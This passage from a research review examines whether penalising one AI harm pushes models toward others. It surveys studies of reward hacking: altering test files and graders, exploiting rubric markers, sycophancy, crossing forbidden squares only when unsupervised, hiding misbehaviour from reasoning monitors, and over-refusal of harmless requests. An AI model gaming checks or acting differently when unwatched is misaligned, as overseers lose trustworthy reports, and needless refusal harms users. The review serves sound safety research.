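Many claims that safety training makes language models worse in other ways rest on comparisons before and after general preference training, which changes far more than one limit. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models (1.4 to 7 billion parameters) on about 100,000 human choices between pairs of answers, which Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. They first trained the models to imitate the preferred answers. They then used reinforcement learning, or a simpler method that learns directly from the pairs, to train the models to favour those answers over the rejected ones.

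| What the researchers measured | Average change after training | Stage responsible for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recognise immoral actions | fell by 31% | both |
| Toxic language | no clear change | – |
| Agreement with stereotypes | rose by 150% | imitation |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | fell by 25% | imitation |
| Leaks of private information | rose by 12% | learning from pairs |

All the changes are relative. Failure to recognise immoral actions, for instance, fell from 56.8% to about 39%.

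These side effects are real, but they do not show displacement, because nobody tightened a limit on immorality. Much of the deterioration came from imitation, before the models had learned to avoid rejected answers. The data may have taught some of the faults directly. A commercial toxicity detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. Li and colleagues suggest that these rates explain why toxicity rose slightly during imitation and fell when the models learned from comparisons.

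They suggest that stereotyping increased because training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users. The bias test measured how often models said "yes" when asked whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements. The ethics test asked whether 983 actions were against human morality, and "yes" was always the correct answer because all the actions were immoral. A model that had merely become more likely to say "yes" would therefore appear both more ethical and more biased. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test and fair statements to the bias test would show how much of each change comes from this tendency.

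The privacy result may have a different explanation. The researchers told a model personal information, asked it to keep the information private, and then asked for that information. Training for helpfulness may make a model more willing to comply with the request to reveal it. If so, the reward caused the leak, which makes this a case of omission.

When Anthropic's researchers introduced the dataset in 2022, they reported that the answer people preferred for its helpfulness was often not the one they preferred for its harmlessness. Too much emphasis on harmlessness produced evasive answers, which are a loss of performance. Preference training improved the larger models' results on many standard tests but worsened those of the smaller models. Because the training data mixed the two aims, these results cannot show what a slightly stricter standard of harmlessness would do on its own. Safe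 RLHF later separated the two kinds of judgement, which makes it possible to test this.

### Refusals and reasoning

Over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, is a measurable form of evasion. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains how safety training can cause it. Developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to associate refusal with the harmless words and phrases in those requests as well as the harmful content. It may then refuse to give advice on killing weeds because the request resembles one for advice on killing a person. The paper's remedy accounts for these harmless triggers during training, and it balanced resisting attacks with answering ordinary questions better than earlier methods did.

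*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that most safety-trained models refuse more harmless requests as they become safer. Its own method, which spreads safety behaviour across more of the network, did not always have this effect. Over-refusal rose slightly in Gemma-2-2B-IT, stayed the same in some other models and fell slightly in Qwen-3-4B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests.

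Over-refusal usually counts as lost performance, because the reward for helpfulness already covers harmless requests. It becomes an unpenalised harm if it leads to an injury that the reward doesn't account for, as when a model withholds first-aid instructions because the question mentions blood. An experiment that counts all refusals equally cannot distinguish lost performance from unpenalised harm.

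*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies how training a model to reason weakens its safety, the reverse of the concern that safety training might weaken reasoning. It uses "displacement" in another sense, for a shift in the model's internal activations along a direction associated with safety. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average shift was away from safety in layer after layer. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the shifts were large but went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Safe behaviour also declined more on prompts with larger shifts away from safety.

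This supports the idea that the two abilities share parts of the network, as truthfulness and refusal did in the steering experiment. But safety training may not harm reasoning by a similar amount, because a developer could use examples that teach the model to refuse while leaving the reasoning components almost unchanged. To test this, researchers would need to score the same model on reasoning problems before and after several strengths of safety training, counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

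### A control case with no limit to tighten

Unpenalised harm can also grow during training when the limits stay the same. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) demonstrates this with text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. In some puzzles, the agent sees a reward while the researchers keep a hidden score that also reflects safety.

In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden square. The agent loses reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score counts the crossing in either case. Without special training, GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. In another puzzle, Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns reward for entering arrow squares in the right direction. GPT-5-mini instead stepped on and off the same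 arrow.

The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models did poorly on both scores, with no such gap between them. After training on Boat Race, the larger models had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, whereas completing laps would have earned about 50. On Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25.

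The last result shows why a gap between two scores is a poor measure of growing harm. The model's hidden score improved substantially during training because it learned to reach the goal, but its observed reward improved more, so the gap widened. To find out whether harm rose, the researchers would need to count how often the model crossed the forbidden square, separately from its success at the task.

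In both puzzles, the reward omits the safety condition, and the models find a high-reward behaviour that violates it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this largely to limited exploration. The models found the shortcut immediately and never tried the safe alternative, so training could not reinforce it. Asking them to explore, giving them a longer memory of their moves and assigning credit to individual steps did not help.

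In this puzzle, tightening a limit on supervised crossings would probably not lead to more unsupervised ones, because the agent does not choose whether the supervisor is present and already has every reason to cross when unsupervised. If the agent could see the supervisor and choose when to start, it could wait until the supervisor was absent. An experimenter could compare the two versions.

The gridworlds also show how a safety score can mislead. In a puzzle about interruption, a larger Qwen model had an excellent hidden score because it did not avoid a square that could shut it down. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. If such a model learned to recognise the square under a tighter limit, its score might fall, because its earlier success was accidental.

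### An experiment that would isolate displacement

A robot experiment could make displacement likely in one setting and unlikely in others, then check whether the results match those predictions. CRAX would be practical for this because Tomilin and colleagues report that it trains agents up to 200 times as fast as comparable suites that run on CPUs. The robot would have to reach a series of goals on a floor that has hazards and fragile vases, under a limit on hazard contacts. It would be able to see the vases, and the simulator would count broken ones without including them in the reward or any cost.

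The experimenter would use three types of floor:

- On the first, the quickest way around each hazard passes close to vases, so a tighter limit should raise breakages.
- On the second, the vases stand among the hazards, so a tighter limit should lower breakages.
- On the third, the vases stand in corners far from both goals and hazards, so breakages should hardly change.

If breakages rose equally on all three floors, clumsier driving would be a more likely explanation than a new route.

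The experimenter should first train an agent without a limit and record its hazard cost. If that cost is about 100, suitable limits might be 80, 60, 40, 20 and 10. Several limits are needed because tightening the limit may first raise breakages and then lower them, as happened with obstruction for the delivery robot. Every agent should start from the same distribution of untrained networks and receive the same number of training steps. The experimenter should average results over many late checkpoints, since a single one may fall at the top or bottom of a swing in the multiplier.

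For each limit, the experimenter would report goals reached per episode, and hazard contacts and broken vases both per episode and per goal. A robot that stands still breaks no vases, so the number broken with no limit measures the harm from leaving vases unconstrained. The displacement rate is meaningful only between limits where hazard contacts clearly fell.

The number of training runs needed depends on how much results vary between runs. Suppose average breakages differ between runs with a standard deviation of 3, and the experimenter wants to detect a rise of 2. With ten runs at each limit, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √(2/10), or about 1.3, so a rise of 2 could easily be chance. With 40 runs at each limit, it is about 0.7, which is small enough to detect the rise. Tomilin and colleagues found that confidence intervals narrow quickly up to five runs and slowly after that,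 so ten is a reasonable number for comparing training methods, though detecting a small side effect may take more.

Three further experiments would help to explain any rise in breakages. Doubling the training time at the loosest and tightest limits would show whether the rise disappears as the robots become more skilful. Another group of robots could also be penalised for breaking vases. If they kept to the hazard limit and still reached nearly as many goals, the designer could prevent the displacement with little loss of performance. Robots trained at a limit of 20 could continue training, half at 20 and half at 80. If breakages fell only among those moved to 80, that would show the harm is reversible.

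The same design would work for a language model with a limit on dangerous instructions. The developer would train copies of one model at several limits, with the same prompts and reward, and score each copy for false claims, privacy leaks and stereotyping on tests kept out of training. "Yes" and "no" should be the correct answer to equal numbers of test questions. The developer could also predict each change in score from the covariances among the answers of the model with the loosest limit, which would test the covariance formula on harms that have no penalty.

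An experiment on a language model also needs a control for damage to shared parts of the network. Researchers could train some copies with a limit on something harmless, such as semicolons, set so that these copies lose about as much reward as those restricted from giving dangerous instructions. If false claims rose just as much in the copies with the harmless limit, the restriction on dangerous instructions would not be the specific cause.

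## Language models after known exploits are penalised

Developers who catch a language model hacking its reward often penalise that exploit and continue training. The penalty works much like a tighter constraint, because it lowers the reward for one harmful behaviour and leaves the others unpenalised. Harm has moved if the model then uses another exploit more than it would have without the penalty. Finding a second exploit after the first has gone is weaker evidence of this, because a flawed reward may encourage several exploits at once and people tend to notice the most common one first.

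### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, add penalties while training is still under way. They call the method Dynalize. It starts from an ordinary reward model and gives each reply a reward of

r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of listed bad habits in the reply),

where r_RM is the reward model's score. A habit therefore still pays if it adds more than 0.5 to that score. A large language model, the proposer, keeps the list up to date:

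1. Every five training steps, the proposer reads 32 recent replies, two for each of 16 prompts. It also sees whether each reply scored above or below the average of all the replies to the same prompt.
2. It looks for flaws in the replies that scored above average, because training reinforces those. It can propose a penalty only if it finds the flaw under at least two prompts.
3. A second check rejects any proposal that repeats an active penalty. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
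4. A smaller model, the judge, checks every training reply against the whole list.
5. When none of the sampled replies shows a listed habit, Dynalize retires that penalty. A retired penalty can return, as one on overlong stories did.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks. In counselling, it wrote the next reply to a patient, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, using a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for writing. In the table, "late" means the average over the last quarter of training.

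| Training | Counselling quality: best / late | Counselling reward-model score, late | Writing quality: best / late | Writing reward-model score, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 / 3.39 | 1.00 | 58.9 / 56.0 | 12.19 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 / 3.84 | 0.92 | 62.1 / 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell, but with Dynalize's penalties, quality stayed close to its best. In counselling, the penalties lowered the reward model's score by only 0.08, a gap at which it would predict that a psychologist would prefer the unpenalised reply about 52% of the time. The penalised model had evidently found other ways to earn nearly the same score, and these could have been new exploits. They seem to have been mostly better replies, because ratings improved on all five of the benchmark's criteria, from professional ethics to natural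 communication. The same language model served as the proposer and the benchmark's judge, which might have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges also put Dynalize ahead.

The proposer added 20 penalties in counselling, mostly for habits of style such as stacking several questions or lecturing the patient. By the end of training, replies from the unpenalised model showed more than four of these habits on average, while replies from the Dynalize model showed fewer than two. This count covers only penalised habits, so it would miss any new ones that replaced them. The quality ratings are more likely to reflect new habits, because the benchmark's judge does not work from the list of penalties.

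The habit of opening counselling replies with "Okay" allows a more direct check. Without penalties, the share of replies that began this way grew from almost none to about 60%. Under Dynalize it grew in the same way until step 47, when a penalty on filler openings explicitly covered it. Five penalties on other habits were already in place by then. If those five had pushed the model towards "Okay", the habit should have spread faster than in the unpenalised run. It did not, so the reward model alone explains its growth, and this was a case of omission. This evidence covers only one habit, in one run with penalties and one without.

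One pattern in the list of penalties looks more like displacement. Five of the 20 penalties, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern explanations that the patient did not ask for. The model may have kept finding variants that the existing wording did not cover, which would fit the "nearest unblocked strategy" argument. Or the proposer may have described the same behaviour five times, and the duplicate check missed the repeats. Comparing how often each variant appeared with and without the earlier penalties would distinguish these two possibilities.

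### A reward model trained to resist known exploits

Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model itself, which is their most relevant test for displacement. For each prompt, they took a reply that showed none of the listed counselling habits and that the original reward model scored in the top quarter. They paired it with a reply that showed at least one habit. They added about 15,000 of these new pairs to the roughly 30,000 in the original training data.

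The language model trained on the new reward model hacked it again. Quality rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, and the bad habits that the proposer found were mostly different from those in the first run. The usual test of a reward model would not have revealed this, because the old and new versions agreed with human choices on almost the same share of test pairs (78.5% and 78.6%).

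A different list does not by itself show that the correction caused the new habits. The proposer reads a small random sample of replies, so its lists would differ somewhat even between two runs on the same reward model. Baldo and colleagues also ran a version of the original training with multi-turn conversations with a simulated patient, and some of the habits were the same. Because some habits recur when the reward model stays the same, chance is a less likely explanation for a list that is mostly new.

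The new habits may also have been present all along. Searching the first model's replies for the habits on the second list would test this. If they were just as common there, the correction only made them easier to notice. If they were rare, training against the old exploits brought out new ones, and the harm moved to them. The fall from over four listed habits to under two doesn't answer the question, because it comes from a different intervention and counts only habits the proposer had already found. It does show that penalties can reduce the habits they target, while the retrained reward model shows how quickly a fixed list of targets can go out of date.

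Another attempt at retraining had more success with the exploits it targeted. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find exploits in a reward model, then retrained the reward model on what it found. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised sycophancy, or agreement with users who are wrong, from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the retrained reward model, sycophancy rose only to 43.1%. Retraining therefore prevented nearly three-quarters of the increase in sycophancy, and a little under half of the increase in cheating on coding tests. These figures measure known exploits, while Baldo and colleagues measured the overall quality of replies, so both results can be right.

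### Exploits that rise and fall together

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether a defence against one exploit affects others. They trained a classifier to detect exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activations, and cut the reward of any answer it flagged. The table shows the results of training the classifier on only one kind of exploit.

| Classifier trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on coding tests |
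|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Needless length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Cheating on coding tests | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

Every exploit became less frequent under every classifier, which is the opposite of displacement. However, a classifier trained to detect needless length may also detect sycophancy. In that case sycophancy was penalised too, and the table shows how broadly one penalty can apply but not what happens to exploits it doesn't cover.

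Their experiment in the other direction avoids this problem. When they trained a model to exploit the reward for coding, its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded it for agreeing with users. The two exploits seem to share parts of the network. In the steering experiment, truthfulness and refusal also shared parts of a network, and the overlap made one fault worse as the other improved. Here, training away one exploit should instead weaken the other.

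*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that reconstructs the reward a finished model seems to have learned and identifies the features most active in known examples of hacking. Primal-dual training then uses a multiplier to keep the contribution of those features under an explicit limit. In a model that had become too cautious, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.8%. The model still refused 90.9% of dangerous requests, compared with 89.8% before, so it did not become more compliant with them, which was the most obvious risk.

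### A penalty that covers every known exploit

Harm can move only if the model has an exploit that the penalty does not cover. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where no such exploit is known. The model is given some numbers and has to combine them arithmetically to reach a target. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by editing the files that set the puzzle and check the answer. A separate check, which is never used in training, records whether the model really solved the puzzle.

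Only two of eight models learned to tamper during reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not tampered and trained them to imitate about 15,600 answers from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which involved tampering. After this training and further reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model tampered in 96% of its final test answers. The researchers tried several remedies on this model.

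| Remedy | Tampering | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty for tampering | below 20% | recovers and keeps improving |
| Mild ban in the instructions | below 20% | about 40% |
| Strict ban in the instructions | below 20% | falls to zero |
| Tampered examples removed before imitation | near zero | about 78% |

Under the strict ban, the model stopped tampering but also stopped solving puzzles. Under the flat penalty, an honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failure earned 0, and a tampered answer earned 1 − p, with p set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Tampering earned a higher reward than failing even at the largest penalty, so it is not obvious why the penalty worked.

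The training algorithm offers an explanation. It compares several answers to the same puzzle, reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. Suppose a share s of the answers solve the puzzle, a share h tamper and a share f fail. The average score is then s + h(1 − p). Because s, h and f add up to 1, a tampered answer scores below this average exactly when

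s / (s + f) > 1 − p.

The left side is the success rate among honest attempts. A penalty of 0.25 therefore discourages tampering only on puzzles where more than 75% of honest attempts succeed. For penalties of 0.5 and 0.75, the thresholds are 50% and 25%. This fits the finding that larger penalties suppressed tampering better. If this reasoning is right, any remaining tampering should be concentrated on the hardest puzzles, where honest attempts almost never succeed and tampering still scores above the average. Sorting the tampered answers by puzzle difficulty would test this.

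This experiment left little room for harm to shift elsewhere, because every known way of tampering involves changing a file, and comparing the files before and after catches any change. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always altered the check on its answer, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to tamper without any examples always altered the puzzle. Researchers could test displacement better by penalising only the method a model already uses and checking whether it switches to the other.

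Penalising the exploit in the puzzles also reduced another kind of cheating that the penalty did not cover. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the model sometimes wrote code that fitted only the tests it could see. Among answers that passed those tests, the share that cheated in this way fell from 38% with no penalty during puzzle training to 15% with the largest penalty. On a second set of coding problems, it fell from 14% to 3%. Some harm remained on HumanEval, where the original model had cheated on only 3% of passing answers.

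A detector that examines files also avoids the need to penalise a model's written reasoning. Penalising that reasoning can remove the sign of misbehaviour without stopping the misbehaviour itself. Khalifa and colleagues cite earlier work on this danger.

### Whether honest work still pays

When a penalty cancels the gain from one exploit, the model can do the task honestly or look for another exploit. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, examine what determines which it does. They trained two small models on programming problems and gave them access to the code that marks their answers, without telling them to use it.

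Both models went through the same three phases in each of five repeated runs. For about ten steps, they often tried to interfere with the marking, but did it badly and earned little reward. For about the next 15 steps, they tried to solve the problems honestly, but rarely succeeded because the problems were of medium and high difficulty. After about step 25, they went back to interfering with the marking, this time using a different method that worked, and this soon dominated their behaviour.

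Wu and Tang suspected that the return to cheating depended on how little reward the models got for honest solutions. When they tested this with easier problems, Phi-4-mini did not return to cheating, but Llama, which still solved fewer of them, did. In a second test, they kept the easier problems and capped the number of correct answers that could influence each training step, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Both models returned to cheating sooner when the cap was lower.

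The cap is the stronger evidence, because it changes how much training reinforces honest success without changing the problems or the model's ability. But the first exploit in this study failed without being penalised, so the study is evidence about why a model turns to a second exploit and does not show the effect of a tighter limit.

Honest work can protect against a new exploit in two ways. In Countdown-Code with a penalty, honest solutions receive more reward than tampered ones, so training favours honest solutions even if the model can already tamper. In Wu and Tang's unpenalised runs, a successful exploit received as much reward as a correct solution and required less skill. Honest success could make Phi-4-mini less likely to discover the exploit, but it did not remove the incentive to use it. Longer training on the easy problems might therefore have ended differently.

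A further experiment changed that incentive by adding penalties. One version penalised answers that another language model flagged because they seemed to exploit the marking. The other reduced the reward when the model's internal activations resembled those it produces for text about taking shortcuts. Each cell gives the share of test answers in which the model cheated when it had access to the marking, then the share of problems it solved without access.

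| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating / solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating / solved |
|---|---|---|
| Access to marking, no penalty | 99.9% / 1.2% | 78.9% / 1.9% |
| Access, penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% / 8.1% | 23.6% / 4.3% |
| Access, penalty from internal activations | 24.9% / 12.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% |
| No access during training | 2.5% / 15.2% | 1.9% / 6.8% |

With either penalty, the models cheated less and solved more tasks, so part of their effort went back to solving tasks legitimately. Both penalties were also broad, since the judge's instructions did not name any particular exploit, and this left the models less to gain by switching from one exploit to another.

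These results support a condition like the one for the delivery robot, which used the pavement only because the harmless route earned less reward. Once one exploit is penalised, a language model should do the task honestly if that earns more reward than the best remaining exploit it can find, and otherwise switch to that exploit. Displacement is therefore most likely on tasks that are too hard for the model, and raising its success rate on those tasks may do as much to prevent displacement as adding another penalty.

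### Checklists as rewards

On open-ended tasks such as medical advice, it is harder to tell whether honest work is rewarded, because no program can check the answer. Developers often grade answers with a rubric instead, which is a checklist of criteria for each question. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the marks.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares training with a weak marker and a strong one. In tests on medical answers, the weak marker agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. As training with the weak marker went on, the share of newly awarded points that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong marker, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

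The strong marker wrongly awarded about one-seventh as many points as the other marker, but the mix of mistakes was nearly identical. Both gave credit for partly met criteria, for claims the answer only implied and for vague matches. If the stricter marker had pushed the model towards the mistakes it still misses, the mix should have changed.

Stricter marking also reduced harm outside the rubric, so the displacement was negative. Judges who did not see the rubric rated answers from 1 to 7. Training with the weak marker lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training with the strong marker lowered it by only 0.95 and 0.31. The comparison differs slightly from tightening a limit, because the strong marker was more accurate as well as stricter. The researchers also trained each version only once.

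Training with the strong marker did not fix what the rubric left out. In medicine, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. Answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise, much as Wang and Huang's model predicts for qualities that an evaluation neglects. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to rewarding answers for including something, and less than 9% to penalising errors or unwanted content.

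*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how rubrics add up points. A medical answer that leaves out urgent advice can regain the lost points by mentioning several minor matters. This resembles safety compensation under a limit on average cost, except that good and bad points offset each other within one answer. The next table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model. Coverage is its score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that doctors wrote.

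| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, maximum length halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, so a length limit was a natural remedy to try. It made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness, because the model still left out or buried the important advice. This is another case of omission, since the same harm was present before the limit.

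Grouping the criteria worked better because it changed what the model was rewarded for. Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. When points for each criterion were added up, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the same criteria had to be met in groups, naming an item no longer raised the reward. Recommending a needless, risky test still lowered the reward by only 1.4 points, but rewriting the groups to include explicit conditions for failure increased that penalty to 5.8.

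The rewritten groups reward empty padding less, but a model can still make up for failing one group by earning points in another, so adding material can still raise its score. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800, though more of the added material had real content. Appropriateness also remained well below the untrained model's 54.1.

Two other methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at every training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. A test environment would let researchers check whether such repairs move the harm elsewhere. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in the marker and observe when a model begins to exploit them, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement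 Learning*. Researchers could plant two biases, penalise the model for exploiting one, and compare how often it exploits the other with and without the penalty. Because they would have planted both biases themselves, they would not need a proposer to notice the new exploit.

### Caution in one stage of training and hacking in the next

A restriction might also move harm from one stage of training to another. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model conservatively at first makes it hack its reward more in later training. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a setting β that controlled how strongly training kept it close to its original behaviour. They then trained it on mathematics problems, using three small reward models to supply the reward, and tracked its true accuracy.

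They measured hacking by how much the reward models' score rose relative to accuracy, added up over the second stage. The total was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle value and 145.8 at the highest. They suggest that a conservative model gives less varied answers, that the reward models disagree more on those answers, and that training then exploits the disagreement.

The evidence for this is weak. With only three settings, the results would fall in increasing order one time in six by chance, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The second stage also had its own penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour, with a formula that contains β. A higher β therefore changed both stages, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of early caution.

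The explanation has problems too. The randomness of the model's answers was nearly the same at all three settings, at about 0.81 to 0.82 on the paper's scale. The paper's proposition is that randomness cannot rise as β increases, but the proof in its appendix concludes that it cannot fall. The measure of hacking also divides each score by its starting value, so it can produce extreme results when that value is close to zero. This seems to have happened in the run with the lowest β, where the gap between the two scores reached about −3 million. The measure counts only positive gaps, so this one did not affect the total of 31.1.

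Early caution could still have the effect that Sahoo and colleagues propose. A better test would vary β only in the first stage, repeat each setting several times and report accuracy directly. It would also need to show that any extra hacking came from the restriction itself. A more conservative first stage may leave the model less skilled at the task, and a model that gets little reward from doing the task properly has a stronger incentive to find an exploit.

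## How much a set of constraints must cover

In the Countdown-Code puzzles, one penalty could cover every known way of cheating, because each of them changed a file. Most tasks offer more ways to do harm. The designer of a delivery robot can limit collisions and obstructed pavements, but will probably never think of everything the robot might damage. How much this matters depends on what the list of constraints has to achieve. It could meet any of three standards:

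- Full coverage: every harm that people care about has its own cost and limit.
- Substitute coverage: a limit applies to every harm that the agent could increase to win back reward it loses under a tighter limit.
- General restraint: something that names no particular harm, such as a penalty for any large change to the surroundings, keeps the unlisted harms low.

Even if no list of limits is ever complete, tightening one limit does not necessarily push harm elsewhere. An optimal agent shifts to a harm the list doesn't limit only if some route does more of that harm and earns more reward than every harmless way of complying. Under substitute coverage, any such route also uses a harm that already has a limit, however many other harms the list leaves out.

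### Which harms need a limit

In the delivery robot example, a designer could check for substitutes by comparing rewards. Route A, through the square, earns 10 with 0.5 collisions per trip. Route C, around the edge of town, earns 5 with none. A mix of the two obstructs nobody and earns 5 + 10k at k collisions per trip. An optimal robot would take a route that does some other harm only if it earns more than the mix does at the same collision rate. Route B, along the pavement, has 0.1 collisions per trip and earns 8, while the mix would earn 6. A route across a flower bed with 0.1 collisions and a reward of 5.5 would earn less than the mix, so the designer could safely leave flower beds off the list.

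Suppose a route through a park earns 7.8 with 0.1 collisions, but damages the grass on every trip. At a collision limit of 0.1, the robot does not use the park route because B earns slightly more. If the designer then limits obstruction to 0.2 per trip, the robot takes B on 20% of trips and drives through the park on the other 80%. Checking only the robot's best route before the obstruction limit was added would have revealed the pavement obstruction but not the grass damage. To achieve substitute coverage, the designer must also check what the robot would do after each new limit.

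Substitute coverage does not address harms that the constraints simply omit, such as noise that the robot makes on every route, or displacement that is not caused by reward, as in the steering experiment.

### What a second limit costs

Without the park route, and with the collision limit still at 0.1, the loss from limiting obstructions to 0.2 per trip is easy to calculate.

1. The robot takes B on 20% of trips, as often as the new limit permits. This uses up 0.02 of the collision allowance.
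2. The remaining 0.08 lets it take A on 0.08 ÷ 0.5 = 16% of trips.
3. It takes C on the other 64%.

The reward is 0.16 × 10 + 0.20 × 8 + 0.64 × 5 = 6.4, down from 8 when the robot took B every time. The robot causes 0.8 fewer obstructions per trip, so it gives up 2 units of reward for each obstruction it avoids. If people would accept an obstruction in exchange for less than that, the designer should set a looser limit.

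| Collision limit | No obstruction limit: reward / obstructions | Obstruction limit of 0.2: reward / obstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 0.42 | 9.6 / 0.2 | 9.6 / 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 9 / 0.5 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 8 / 1 | 6.4 / 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 5.6 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 0.2 |
| 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |

Some harm still shifts from collisions to obstruction even when both are constrained. As the collision limit falls from 0.5 to 0.42, obstruction rises from zero to 0.2. Below 0.42, the robot has to replace A with C, which loses 10 units of reward per collision avoided instead of 5. The loss was smaller above 0.42 because part of the harm shifted to people on the pavement.

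A longer list of constraints can also make the task impossible. If roadworks close route C, the robot can meet the collision limit of 0.1 by always taking B, or the obstruction limit by always taking A, but it cannot meet both. Even if it takes B on 20% of trips, the most the obstruction limit allows, it causes 0.42 collisions.

Primal-dual training would keep raising both multipliers until the reward had almost no influence. If both multipliers used the same step size, the robot would on average take B on about 31% of trips, with 0.38 collisions and 0.31 obstructions, which breaks both limits. If the step size for collisions were ten times as large, it would take B on about 69% of trips. The step sizes would therefore determine who gets hurt, and the designer might not realise they had made that choice.

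If the robot could refuse trips, it could meet both limits by refusing 64% of them, for an average reward of 3.2. This is safer, but the owner would need another way to make most of the deliveries.

### Why nobody can write the full list

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that full coverage is unachievable for the same reasons that contracts between people are incomplete. An ideal contract would specify the right payment for every action in every situation, but economists and legal scholars have long accepted that people usually cannot write one. People cannot foresee every situation, and covering the ones they do foresee may cost more than it is worth. Some terms are also useless because no court could check them, much like rewards that no known learning method can handle.

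Even a simple agreement has gaps. A promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in a reward function are routine and largely unavoidable. Designers may even leave gaps on purpose, planning to revise the reward once they know more.

People manage with incomplete contracts because things outside the contract also guide them. Suppose a worker's contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and says nothing about vases. If a vase is in her path, she will walk around it because she knows that if she broke it, she could lose money, her job or her reputation, and would probably feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to predict in a similar way which actions a community would condemn, and to count that against those actions.

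This would be a general restraint, which in Wang and Huang's model reduces the need for a long list. In the earlier example with three equally valued qualities, measuring a second one raised the work's total value by 0.03 when evaluation drove half of the agent's behaviour, and would raise it by 0.41 if evaluation drove all of it. Their formula implies that the more the agent already cares about unmeasured qualities, the less the designer gains by measuring them. That makes better coverage and better internalised goals substitutes, although Wang and Huang call them complements.

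Social norms do not fully restrain people either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a repair shop whose mechanics misled customers about what needed fixing because they were paid for completed repairs. Those mechanics were subject to the same courts and customs as the worker who spares the vase. The 2018 paper also proposes a research programme, not a working method. A system that predicts disapproval would need a model of it, and an agent could learn to exploit that model's errors.

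Covering every harmful substitute may be possible, even though the case against full coverage is convincing. A warehouse robot with ten possible routes may have only two or three harmful substitutes, but an agent that can write any program or send any message has too many for anyone to check.

### Learning constraints from people who behave well

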